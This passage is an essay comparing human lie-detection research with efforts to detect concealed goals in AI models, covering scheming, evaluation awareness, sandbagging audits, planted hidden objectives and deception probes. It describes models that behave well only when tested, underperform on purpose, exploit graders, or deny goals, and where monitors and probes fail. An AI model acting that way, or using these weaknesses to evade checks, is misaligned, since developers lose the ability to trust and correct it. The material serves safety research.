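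This is the best recent evidence that liars have tells, but a lack of detail is a different kind of cue from a twitch or a change of pitch. A liar has a reason to be vague, because a listener could check any detail he invents. His vagueness may therefore come partly from the need to keep his story consistent rather than from leaked emotion. The cue should also be weakest for a defector who lies only about who sent him, since the rest of his story is true.

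### Checking the story against facts

In most laboratory studies, judges cannot check the statements they hear. A judge might watch a video of a stranger saying that he likes a certain film. Researchers design the task this way to isolate behaviour, but people outside laboratories usually catch lies by other means. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked 202 students to describe a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie. Fewer than 2% had relied only on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. The students could describe only lies they had discovered, but this should not hide cases in which they caught a lie from behaviour.

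In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) tested whether background information helps judges detect lies. Several of their experiments used recordings of students who had played a trivia game for money. During the game, the experimenter left the room and a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers, encouraged the student to cheat. The experimenter later asked the students whether they had cheated. Some judges first received background information, such as how hard the questions were. A judge who knows that hardly anybody gets the questions right has reason to doubt a student who claims to have known the answers. Across the experiments, judges with this kind of information were right about 75% of the time.

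The judges learned how probable the student's story was, which let them compare it with the world, but they learned nothing new about his voice or face. The student could control his expression but couldn't change how difficult the questions were.

Knowing what a person would gain by lying can be even more useful. In *Overlooking the Obvious* (2013), Bond and three colleagues reported that judges who knew only the speakers' incentives detected lies almost perfectly. Judges who also watched the speakers did worse, because the behaviour distracted them from the incentives. For a similar reason, Heuer had doubted the value of collecting more information.

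Almost everybody in the experiment did what the incentives favoured, which made incentives unusually informative. A motive also gives an observer only a base rate for people in that position. It is not an incongruity and, as in the Nosenko case, cannot establish deception by itself.

### Holding back the evidence

Police interviewers often have evidence that a suspect does not know about. If they begin by telling him that his fingerprints were on a stolen briefcase, a guilty man can invent a story that includes touching it. In the strategic use of evidence, a method that Maria Hartwig and Pär Anders Granhag developed with colleagues in Sweden, the interviewer withholds the evidence at first. He asks the suspect for a full account, then asks questions that cover the evidence without revealing it, such as whether the suspect noticed or handled any bags. Once the suspect has committed to his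 account, the interviewer discloses the evidence and asks him to explain it.

An innocent person usually mentions the briefcase, because he has nothing to hide and does not realise that it matters. A guilty person tends to avoid mentioning it or deny having touched it, and so contradicts the fingerprints. The interviewer's questions create an incongruity that did not exist while the suspect was silent. Jones similarly advised analysts to look for experiments that would make an enemy reveal more.

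Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, tested the method by having 41 Swedish police trainees question 82 students. Some of the students had stolen a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, and the others had handled the briefcase for an innocent reason, so the same evidence pointed to both groups. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85% of the students correctly, and the others 56%. If both sets of trainees were as accurate with guilty students as with innocent ones, a verdict of "liar" had a likelihood ratio of about 6 with the training and 1.3 without it.

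The advantage was smaller in a later experiment with American law enforcement officers (Luke and colleagues, 2016). Trained officers judged 65% of the suspects correctly and untrained ones 43%, so having useful evidence does not ensure that an interviewer will use it well. A perfect judge of behaviour could also achieve about 65%, based on Hartwig and Bond's figures.

The method also depends on conditions that experimenters can arrange but investigators often cannot. The interviewer's fact has to be correct, and the suspect must not know that the interviewer has it. An innocent person must also be likely to remember and mention it. Someone who forgets that he moved a briefcase on an unimportant afternoon six months ago will contradict the evidence just as a thief would. In the Nosenko case, some of the CIA's supposed facts about the KGB were wrong.

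Active questioning can be very accurate when these conditions hold. In Levine and colleagues (2014), five experienced interrogators questioned students who had played the trivia game and reached the right conclusion in about 98% of 89 interviews. The interrogators knew the game and, unlike people watching a video, could choose their own questions and persuade students to confess.

### Objections to the experiments

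Ekman and Friesen were writing about serious lies, but many of these experiments used trivial ones. A student who falsely praises a film has little to fear, so he may have no strong emotion to reveal. DePaulo and colleagues found some support for this objection. Cues to deception were more pronounced when liars were motivated to succeed, especially if their self-image was at stake, and when they lied about wrongdoing.

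Judges do not get much better at detecting lies when speakers are motivated to be believed. In experiments that varied motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that lies by motivated speakers were slightly easier to detect. Across the literature, judges were right 53.4% of the time about unmotivated speakers and 53.9% about motivated ones. But motivation made speakers seem less honest whether or not they were lying. An honest defector whose freedom depends on being believed, for example, has as much reason to look frightened as a false one. On silent video, judges believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and only 47% of motivated ones.

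Some studies of real crimes have produced better results. In a 2004 study, Samantha Mann and colleagues showed 99 British police officers video clips of real suspects, and the officers classified about 65% of the statements correctly. Officers who relied on popular signs such as averted eyes did worse than the others. The study had no comparison group of ordinary people, so it is unclear whether the officers were better than other judges or the lies were easier to detect.

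Leanne ten Brinke and a colleague studied people who appealed publicly for the return of missing relatives, some of whom had killed the person they claimed to be looking for. A combination of a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language predicted who was truthful with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that ten Brinke later tested the findings on new cases and they did not hold. A rule often does better on the cases researchers used to find it, because it fits accidental features of those cases as well as real differences between liars and truth-tellers.

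The evidence is more encouraging for cues used together than for cues used alone. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, combined studies that used statistical formulas to predict lying from several behaviours at once. They started from the view that lies are "barely evident in behavior", but found that the formulas classified nearly 70% of statements correctly. The rate was about the same for students and other people, and for lies told with and without strong motivation, which counts against the idea that laboratory lies are a special case. The figure is optimistic for an interrogator, who has to choose his formula before he knows who lied.

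Another objection is that the liars are amateurs, mostly students who have had a few minutes to prepare. But this suggests that the experiments exaggerate how useful tells are against spies. Bond and DePaulo found that planned lies were somewhat harder to detect than unplanned ones, and an intelligence service that sends a false defector can rehearse him for months and reject candidates who lie badly.

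Participants in many experiments also lie because the experimenter told them to, so they may feel no guilt. The trivia game avoids this problem, since the students chose whether to cheat and then whether to lie about it. People who only watched the recordings still had trouble telling who had lied, and the large improvements came from background information and questioning. A false defector also lies under orders and may be proud of it, so in this respect he may resemble the instructed student more than the guilty cheat.

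### What weak tells mean for the dispute

Graham, in *Deception detection research*, says the experiments refute the popular theory that liars leak signs that make them easy to catch in real time. The claim that every deception leaves a detectable incongruity is more modest, because it requires only one incongruity of any kind. Its defenders can also point out that averages may hide individual habits. If one man blinks more when he lies and another blinks less, the average difference may be zero even though each has a tell.

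Someone who already knows how a person behaves might notice such a habit. Bond and DePaulo report that judges who had seen a speaker before were 56% accurate, compared with 52% for judges who had not. Some individual tells may therefore exist, but an intelligence service seldom has recordings of a new defector both lying and telling the truth. Without them, interrogators can't learn a tell peculiar to him until they have caught him by other means.

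These results do little to weaken Jones's view. He advised analysts to test a suspected fake through independent channels, and judges do much better when they can compare a story with facts that the speaker does not control. The results count more against Whaley's rule that every deception creates all the clues needed to detect it. A student lying about his taste in films creates very few clues, and the evidence that could expose him may exist only in his mind.

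Heuer's pessimism about human judgement fits the 54% figure and the finding that judges who already knew the incentives did worse when given extra behavioural evidence. But the experiments with withheld evidence show that deceptive accounts can be told apart from honest ones when someone has a relevant fact and uses it well. The disagreement then depends on how often an investigator has such a fact. Fingerprints can disprove a man's claim that he never touched a briefcase, but not a lie about what he intends to do next month. An interrogator with only the man's words and manner, or a developer with only an AI model's answers, has little reason to expect a useful sign of deception.

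## What a concealed AI goal would have to be consistent with

A false defector has to keep his story consistent with personnel files, the memories of other defectors and his own earlier statements. An AI model that hid a goal from its developers would only have to behave well whenever somebody was checking, because it would have no invented career to defend. It is hard to see what inconsistency that would leave.

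### How a model could come to hide a goal

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and use a training algorithm to adjust them until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Then people or other programs score the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring answers more likely.

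The scores affect what the model does without settling why it does it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. Designers have optimised a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap pursues nothing. A trained model might likewise pursue nothing, or it might search for the plans that do best by a standard of its own, which could differ from the one its developers used in training. The paper's example is a program that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. A program that sought red things would earn the same rewards as one that sought doors. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

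The red-seeking program has a goal that its developers don't know about, but it does nothing to hide that goal, and its behavior would reveal the goal at the first blue door. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about what they called deceptive alignment, in which a model learns what its training rewards and does it as a means to some other end.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) asked how likely training is to produce "schemers", AIs that understand how developers are training them and perform well in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. It argued that if good performance is a useful way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would motivate it, whereas the goals that lead an honest model to perform well are much more specific. Carlsmith gave a subjective probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer, assuming the model pursued goals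 coherently, understood its situation and was somewhat better than humans. He also gave reasons why scheming might not work, such as that training might keep changing the model's goals however well it performed.

### Tested behaviour is not an imitation

Jones's argument applies to imitations, such as a plywood fighter that cannot fly, but good behaviour under test need not be an imitation. Suppose a model with a concealed goal writes an accurate summary of a medical paper because accuracy will earn its developers' trust. The model can do everything the test requires, so checking the summary against the paper will not reveal a fault.

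A developer who trusts the model may be wrong only about what it will do in situations that have not yet come up. An enemy watching the general's airfield was in a similar position once real fighters flew from it.

A lie about a model's goal would also contradict few outside facts. Nosenko's account of when he joined the KGB could conflict with what a former personnel officer remembered, but there is no comparable witness to a model's aims. Carlsmith points out that, on the most common account of scheming, the content of the goal makes no difference to behaviour once the model is performing well for strategic reasons. A model that aimed to enrich a company and one that aimed to ruin it would give the same answers in training.

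People who know about a spy can also expose him. Graves (2026) recalls in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, and the FBI caught him only after getting evidence from a Russian source. If a model's goal arose by accident in training, no foreign agency has a file on it and it has no handler who might defect.

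Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a formal version of this argument. He calls two hypotheses about a model's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developers intend, normatively indistinguishable if they give the same probability to everything an evaluator can observe. His theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
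2. Some possible models vary their behaviour with cues that are correlated with testing.
3. Two of the possible models behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

It follows that no test confined to those situations can tell the two models apart.

The third assumption already assumes most of the conclusion, and the theorem doesn't show that such pairs are common or that training would produce the worse member of a pair. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and accepts that behavioural tests help find failures. The theorem is mainly a reason to doubt that a developer can close the gap by running more tests of the same kind.

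Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with programs that must cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the tests, but only half the time elsewhere. One program avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another crosses carefully when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. In his simulation, both programs rarely failed the tests, but the shortcut program failed almost half the time elsewhere.

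He also describes a program that needs the guardrails to find its way and falls in without them. It has no reason to behave differently under test, but someone who saw only the falls might mistake it for the program that takes shortcuts. So a developer who finds that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests has not shown that the model was deceptive. It may never have learned to cope without some feature of the tests.

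A gap can also go unnoticed because the tests rarely reach it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use. An evaluator who sees only the model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk if the trigger is likely to appear in the tests at most about once. For example, if 1 test question in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 90% chance of not including it.

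Developers may also destroy the evidence they need to detect a concealed goal. If they find sentences about avoiding detection in a model's notes and penalise such sentences in further training, the sentences may stop because the goal is gone or because the model now keeps it out of the notes. In the second case, the developers would be doing the job of the "inside" person in Angleton's scheme, and training would correct the story even if the model had planned nothing. They could keep the notes useful by reading them without training on what they found.

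### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that somebody is testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) treats it as part of situational awareness, a model's ability to understand what it is and what circumstances it is in. Evaluation awareness would be useful to a model with a concealed goal, because the model would need to behave well only when someone was watching.

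*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally about a test from what it says or does about it. A model that never mentions a test may still have detected one. Santos-Grueiro uses "evaluation awareness" more broadly, for any behaviour that depends on cues correlated with testing. By his definition, the program that takes shortcuts when the guardrails are missing is evaluation-aware, even though it has no concept of a test.

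A model can treat tests differently only to the extent that it can tell them from real use, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far its behaviour can differ between the two. The formula for an analyst's best possible test gives a simpler version of this limit when the model is the one guessing. Suppose tests and real conversations are equally common, and the best possible guess about which one the model is in, given the available cues, is right with probability (1 + D)/2. Then the probability of any act in real use can exceed its probability in tests by at most D. If the best guess is right 60% of the time, D is 0.2, so something the model never does in tests can happen in at most 20% of real conversations. If the best guess is right 51% of the time, the limit is 2%.

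Developers can therefore reduce the danger by making their tests resemble real use. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities to escape harder to distinguish from traps, which would force a schemer to either behave well in both or risk exposure. But 2% of several million conversations is still a lot, and the limit applies only to the average. A cue that appears in one real conversation in a million and never in a test hardly improves the model's guesses overall, but whenever it appears, the model can be sure the conversation is real.

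### An auditor's channels

Jones's followers have a good reply that developers can examine more than an AI's behaviour in tests. Developers have more ways to examine an AI than intelligence services have ever had to examine a source.

| What the investigator wants | With a defector | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | He remembers his last answer | Each run can start afresh, with no memory of earlier runs |
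| One detail changed | The rest of the interview changes too | Everything else can stay exactly the same |
| Private thoughts | He can keep them to himself | Many models write out their reasoning before they answer |
| What happens inside | Nobody can observe it directly | Developers can record every number the model computes |
| The past | A few documents and witnesses | The training text, and any copies saved during training |
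| Honest cases for comparison | A handful of defectors | As many models as the developers can afford to train |

Graves, who studies intelligence at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, proposes treating AI models as a counterintelligence problem. In her view, an intelligence agency that gives a model secret files and some discretion has made it something like an insider, and should recheck it periodically as it does its officers. The comparison is imperfect because an agency can pause and copy a model, test it at scale and partly translate its internal activity, none of which it can do to an officer. She thinks an agency that chooses not to examine its models will find that choice hard to defend later.

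Repeated runs help detect a model that occasionally slips. If it reveals its deception in 1 run out of 1,000, then 5,000 runs will include at least one slip more than 99% of the time. But agreement among the runs is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. The same weights produce every run, so a consistent lie will appear in all of them.

A developer can learn more by changing only one detail, such as deleting the phrase that suggests a test, and seeing whether the answer changes. Jones recommended this sort of experiment, but he could not have controlled the conditions nearly as well with the Luftwaffe.

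Comparison cases, which the CIA lacked when it judged Nosenko, may be even more useful. Developers can train some models with a planted goal and others without it, then count how often each kind produces a given anomaly. The counts would let them estimate both probabilities in the likelihood ratio. However, a planted goal may produce different anomalies from one that arose by accident, and developers cannot be certain that the models without the planted goal have no concealed goals.

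The written reasoning is less independent as evidence than it looks, because the model that might be deceiving also writes it. Graves warns that a monitoring channel is "only as good as the subject's inability to perform for it", and gives the example of Ames, who passed his polygraphs. Carlsmith suggests putting models under enough time pressure that they have to reason in notes people can read. If a task is too hard to do without notes, a model that left out its real reasoning would fail the task.

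The best reason to side with Jones is that a model's real motive has to be somewhere in its internal states, and its developers have a complete copy of the model. Hubinger and his colleagues stress that whether a system pursues a goal depends on its internal structure, not its outputs. Two models can give the same good answer for different reasons, so a deceptive model's answer may be genuine even though its apparent motive is fake. Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out how good behaviour serves its goal and checking for chances to escape.

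Evaluators can have a complete copy of a model without understanding it, just as a wartime service that recorded every enemy signal still had to break the cipher. Santos-Grueiro thinks evaluators need evidence beyond behaviour to get round his theorem, but he considers it an open problem to show that a particular internal feature reflects robust alignment instead of a superficial habit. There may also be no extra reasoning to find. A model could be disposed to behave well except when a certain cue appears. Nothing unusual would then happen inside it during tests that lack the cue, and an inspector would have to find the exception in the weights without ever seeing it operate.

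A model's training data is weaker evidence of a concealed goal than it first appears. Graves reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained one model's misbehaviour in a test by the stories it had absorbed about AIs that resist shutdown. But almost every large model has trained on such stories, so finding them in the data does little to show which models have a goal to hide. Text that only one model trained on would be more useful to the developers.

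### Heuer's five approaches applied to a model

Heuer wrote about defectors, so we can only infer how his five approaches would work on AI models. Two of them, looking for anomalies and testing predictions, seem to carry over well.

Developers who look for anomalies can measure honest behaviour, but they have to allow for a lot of innocent variation. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models given narrow additional training contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly. If asked several times whether it had goals its developers did not intend, such a model might answer both yes and no, and the yes would not be a confession.

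Prediction is a useful way to look for concealed goals in AI because a developer can test the same prediction on thousands of copies of a model. As with Nosenko, the hypothesis has to be definite. "This model recommends its developer's products when the user cannot check the alternatives" gives a tester something to look for, and repeated failure to find it counts against the hypothesis. A tester who responds to every test that finds nothing by supposing that the model is more cunning repeats the mistake of the Monster Plot. But he would have better grounds than Bagley's colleagues did if he had separate evidence that the model could recognise his tests.

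The motive approach has the same main weakness when applied to AI. Carlsmith's argument about motive is strong because many different goals would give a model a reason to behave well. For the same reason, the fact that a model would have a motive is weak evidence that it has a concealed goal.

Checking what a model sacrifices by behaving well looks like a weak test for a concealed goal, because a model that answers a million questions honestly may give up nothing that its goal requires. Carlsmith thinks scheming could have drawbacks for a model, since the extra reasoning might lower its performance and waiting means passing up present opportunities, but he allows that these may not matter for some models. Developers could try to make concealment require a larger sacrifice by offering the model a chance to get what it is supposedly after. Refusal is evidence of good faith only if the model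 believed the offer was real, since a model that suspects a trap loses nothing by refusing.

The litmus test depends on having a trustworthy standard to compare the model with. Developers' trust in an older model could be misplaced, as Angleton's trust in Golitsyn was. Two models with similar training could also share the same fault, and Carlsmith worries that AIs could have similar motives and coordinate with each other. A record that the developers hold independently is a safer standard. They can ask a model what it did during a task and compare its answer with the log. This can expose a lie about what the model did, but it can't expose a lie about the model's goal unless the model also lied about its actions to protect that goal.

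### Whether models have goals to conceal

All of this assumes that a model can have a goal stable enough to hide. Hubinger and his colleagues acknowledged that they assumed coherent goals and that this assumption needed more work. Carlsmith allows that a model's goals may be a tangle of rules of thumb, habits of attention and impulses that training keeps altering. He also discusses whether a schemer's goal might drift, since its content doesn't affect how the model performs. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* cites the "hot mess" theory of the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggests that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.

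*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read human abilities into the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory. It describes a common kind of experiment in which researchers give a model a goal, in one case adding that nothing else matters, and then let it find information that points to a conflicting goal. A model that keeps pursuing the goal it was given may simply be following instructions.

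The critics also question whether a model's written reasoning explains its answers. Some researchers suspect deception when the reasoning and the answer conflict, but the reasoning may never have been an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. In that case, the conflict would be an anomaly rather than an incongruity.

If the critics are right, concealed goals are rare in present models and most suspicious findings have innocent explanations. These models can still do harm without hiding a plan. Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to train models to pursue goals over long periods, so the incoherence of present models is poor evidence about later ones. A model too erratic to keep a goal would also be bad at hiding one, and training that made it more consistent would probably remove many of the slips an auditor could have caught.

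## Audits of AI models for concealed goals and deception

Researchers can plant a goal in a model, train the model to deny having it, and then ask investigators who don't know the goal to find it. Unlike the CIA officers who argued about Nosenko, these investigators eventually learn whether they were right. Most of the evidence on detecting concealed goals in AI comes from such experiments.

### Searching for a planted goal

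Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an audit for a concealed goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that grade answers during training, even where the grading was faulty, and to keep this aim secret. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because the graders supposedly gave extra credit for it. Four teams then investigated the model. Three could study its internal states and search its training data as well as talk to it, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to it, and did not find the aim.

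Only one team had less access, which is too few to prove that access made the difference, but it is a plausible explanation. Any team could have received strange recipes from the model, but these look like ordinary mistakes. The training data contained documents about the faults that the model had learned to exploit, which an ordinary model would not have seen. The extra access therefore probably helped most with the third of the four steps, telling an incongruity from an innocent anomaly. The game included no innocent models, so the teams' rate of false accusations is unknown.

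A human team can audit a model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, avoided this problem by using AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such an agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Further training had made the models much less likely to confess to their behaviours. The agent investigated each model sixteen times with each of 13 sets of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

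The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, and gave the agent all the results. Tools that examined internal states helped with some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools. This is a little surprising after the earlier game. Perhaps the training data mattered more than the internal states in that game.

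The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training.

Many failures came at the last step, when the auditing agent had to notice the incongruity and act on it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A tool that examined its internal states found activity associated with the input and output formats of programming competitions. Despite this good clue, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool altered the models' internal states to make them more honest, but it often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false confessions, and its success rate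 fell to 22.3%.

An attempt could also count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. This fairly tests whether an auditor can produce a useful lead, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know which guess to believe.

Some models also reveal their planted biases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing agent that searched for planted biases in models trained for medical tasks. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it through conversation (correlation 0.79). A high success rate may therefore show only that the models readily stated their biases.

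### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran to see whether investigators could catch this. Unlike the game run by Marks and colleagues, it included innocent models. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless they received a secret password, which let the red team prove that they had the hidden ability. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A "blue team" of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging.

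In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal states. In the second, it had 80 more and could also train the models further. The table gives the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model:

| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
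| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team wrote that it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It had accused all three honest models and one of the two sandbaggers, so an accusation had a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and was, if anything, evidence that a model was honest. Five models are too few to measure a rate, and the investigators may have been more suspicious because they knew someone was trying to fool them. The result still resembles Whaley's ten captured plans, of which the targets judged only one correctly.

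Most of the trouble was at the third step. The blue team mistook the odd habits, which were innocent anomalies, for incongruities. Its detectors of deceptive internal states correctly flagged a sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms over the odd habits, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the blue team could run something close to what Jones called an experiment. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and then tested it again. A weak model should learn little from one example, but a model that already has the ability may start using it. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on the one task where Oak was underperforming, but Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have worked there too. However, honest models sometimes improved after the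 training as well, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

Developers can avoid part of this difficulty. Training on a correct example removed the underperformance in both sandbagging models, and developers can train every model this way without knowing which ones need it. Taylor and colleagues recommend doing so for now. An intelligence service has no equivalent treatment that would make a false defector honest and leave a genuine one unharmed.

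### Probes

The detectors that the blue team distrusted were probes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses some of the numbers a model computes internally to score how likely it is that the model is being deceptive. If a model's internal states differ when it deceives, a probe could catch lies that look exactly like honest answers from the outside.

The best-known design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They gave a model the same factual statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and recorded its internal states each time. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that distinguished the two sets of recordings. Because they left out the end of each statement, the probe could not simply learn which statements were true. They also tested it on quite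 different behaviour, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information.

The published probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set its alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

Even the corrected figure gives a likelihood ratio of about 73, far higher than that of any human tell. But if 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, then among a million responses the probe would flag about 73 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. An investigator would need a quick way to check the flagged responses.

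The 1% figure is optimistic for harder material, because Cooney and colleagues set it using ordinary requests to an assistant. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that these probes often flag fiction and role-play. They tested several kinds of probe on ten sets of examples and measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The standard design averaged 0.689. On one set it scored 0.374, meaning it tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

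Natarajan and colleagues then built probes for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, using the list in the National Research Council's 1991 review. When they picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797, but the best single probe for all ten sets averaged only 0.721. An auditor may therefore need to guess the kind of deception before she can look for it. These results are some evidence against the idea that every deception leaves the same internal trace.

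*Liars' Bench* (2025), Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues' collection of honest and dishonest answers, gave similarly discouraging results. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes and a rival method did little better than chance in many of its settings. It is also unclear what a probe detects when it works. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that some probes detected whether a model was working under deceptive instructions, regardless of whether it deceived anyone. Such a probe could be useful as a warning, but it would not detect a model that deceives without instructions.

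### Why nobody can yet validate a detector

To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need examples they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples do not yet exist for the deception that matters most, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

They first point out that deceptive behaviour may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without having any view of what they believe. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to a user called Alice could do so without any idea of fooling her. Success at detecting this reflex would be poor evidence that a method can detect deception by a model that plans.

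Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test, the instructions cast a model as an agent guarding secret documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its ramrod posture before assuring the President that all was well. The answer would count as dishonest under the test's rules, but it reads like fiction written on request. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

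Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If the instruction really changed what Gemini believed about itself, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

The likelihood ratio for an alarm is the rate at which a detector catches deceptions divided by its false alarm rate, and these problems affect the two rates differently. Developers can estimate the false alarm rate from millions of ordinary conversations, but they have no comparable collection of real strategic deceptions from which to estimate the first rate. An alarm might therefore be strong evidence of deception or worthless, and a clean result is just as hard to interpret.

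Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, including training models to hold a known belief and then lie about it. They think this would help but not settle the matter, because someone would still have to confirm that the training worked, which is difficult with a model that has learned to hide a belief.

### Detecting lies that training has instilled

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to supply better examples. They trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief or follow a hidden policy, and kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. One model believed that its user was a woman. When they asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when they asked directly whether it knew the user's sex, it denied knowing. Together, the two answers form the kind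 of incongruity that Jones looked for.

The researchers then tested four detectors. When they instructed models to lie, three detectors that used internal states or the probabilities of the model's answers had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. On the trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, another AI model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82. But the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning exposed, which gave this detector an unfair advantage. They concluded that current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but could not support confident claims about what a model believes.

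Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes, which combine information from many words and several stages of the model's computation, on about 163,000 example conversations. Following an approach that Smith and colleagues had discussed, they aimed to detect statements a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. This makes the examples easier to label, but the probes are not designed to catch true statements that mislead, such as Athanasius's reply to his pursuers.

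The researchers tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them made by Cooney and colleagues. When asked, each model denied having its real goal as well as goals it did not have, and the probe had to separate the false denials from the true ones. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others. A much simpler method, which asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

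The remaining model underperformed on mathematics questions, and the probe scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this habit when they asked. They have some evidence, since the score rose to 0.93 after they showed the model an example of its own behaviour. Their explanation may well be right, but if a detector's failures can always be attributed to the model not really lying, no result can count against the detector. Believers in the Monster Plot protected their theory from Nosenko's helpful leads in much the same way.

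Their most troubling result concerns a model they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs. The model behaved normally with customers on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of the goal to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free customers, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free customers in some sense does not believe it has the goal. With those customers, the model is much like Bell and Whaley's dormant spy before he is activated.

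Probes may be more useful for monitoring models at work than for questioning them. In another experiment, the researchers told AI agents to carry out a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one. After the sabotage began, their best probe on one model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps than an AI monitor reading a record of its actions, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers set the threshold on the same data they used to measure performance, so these figures are probably a little too high.

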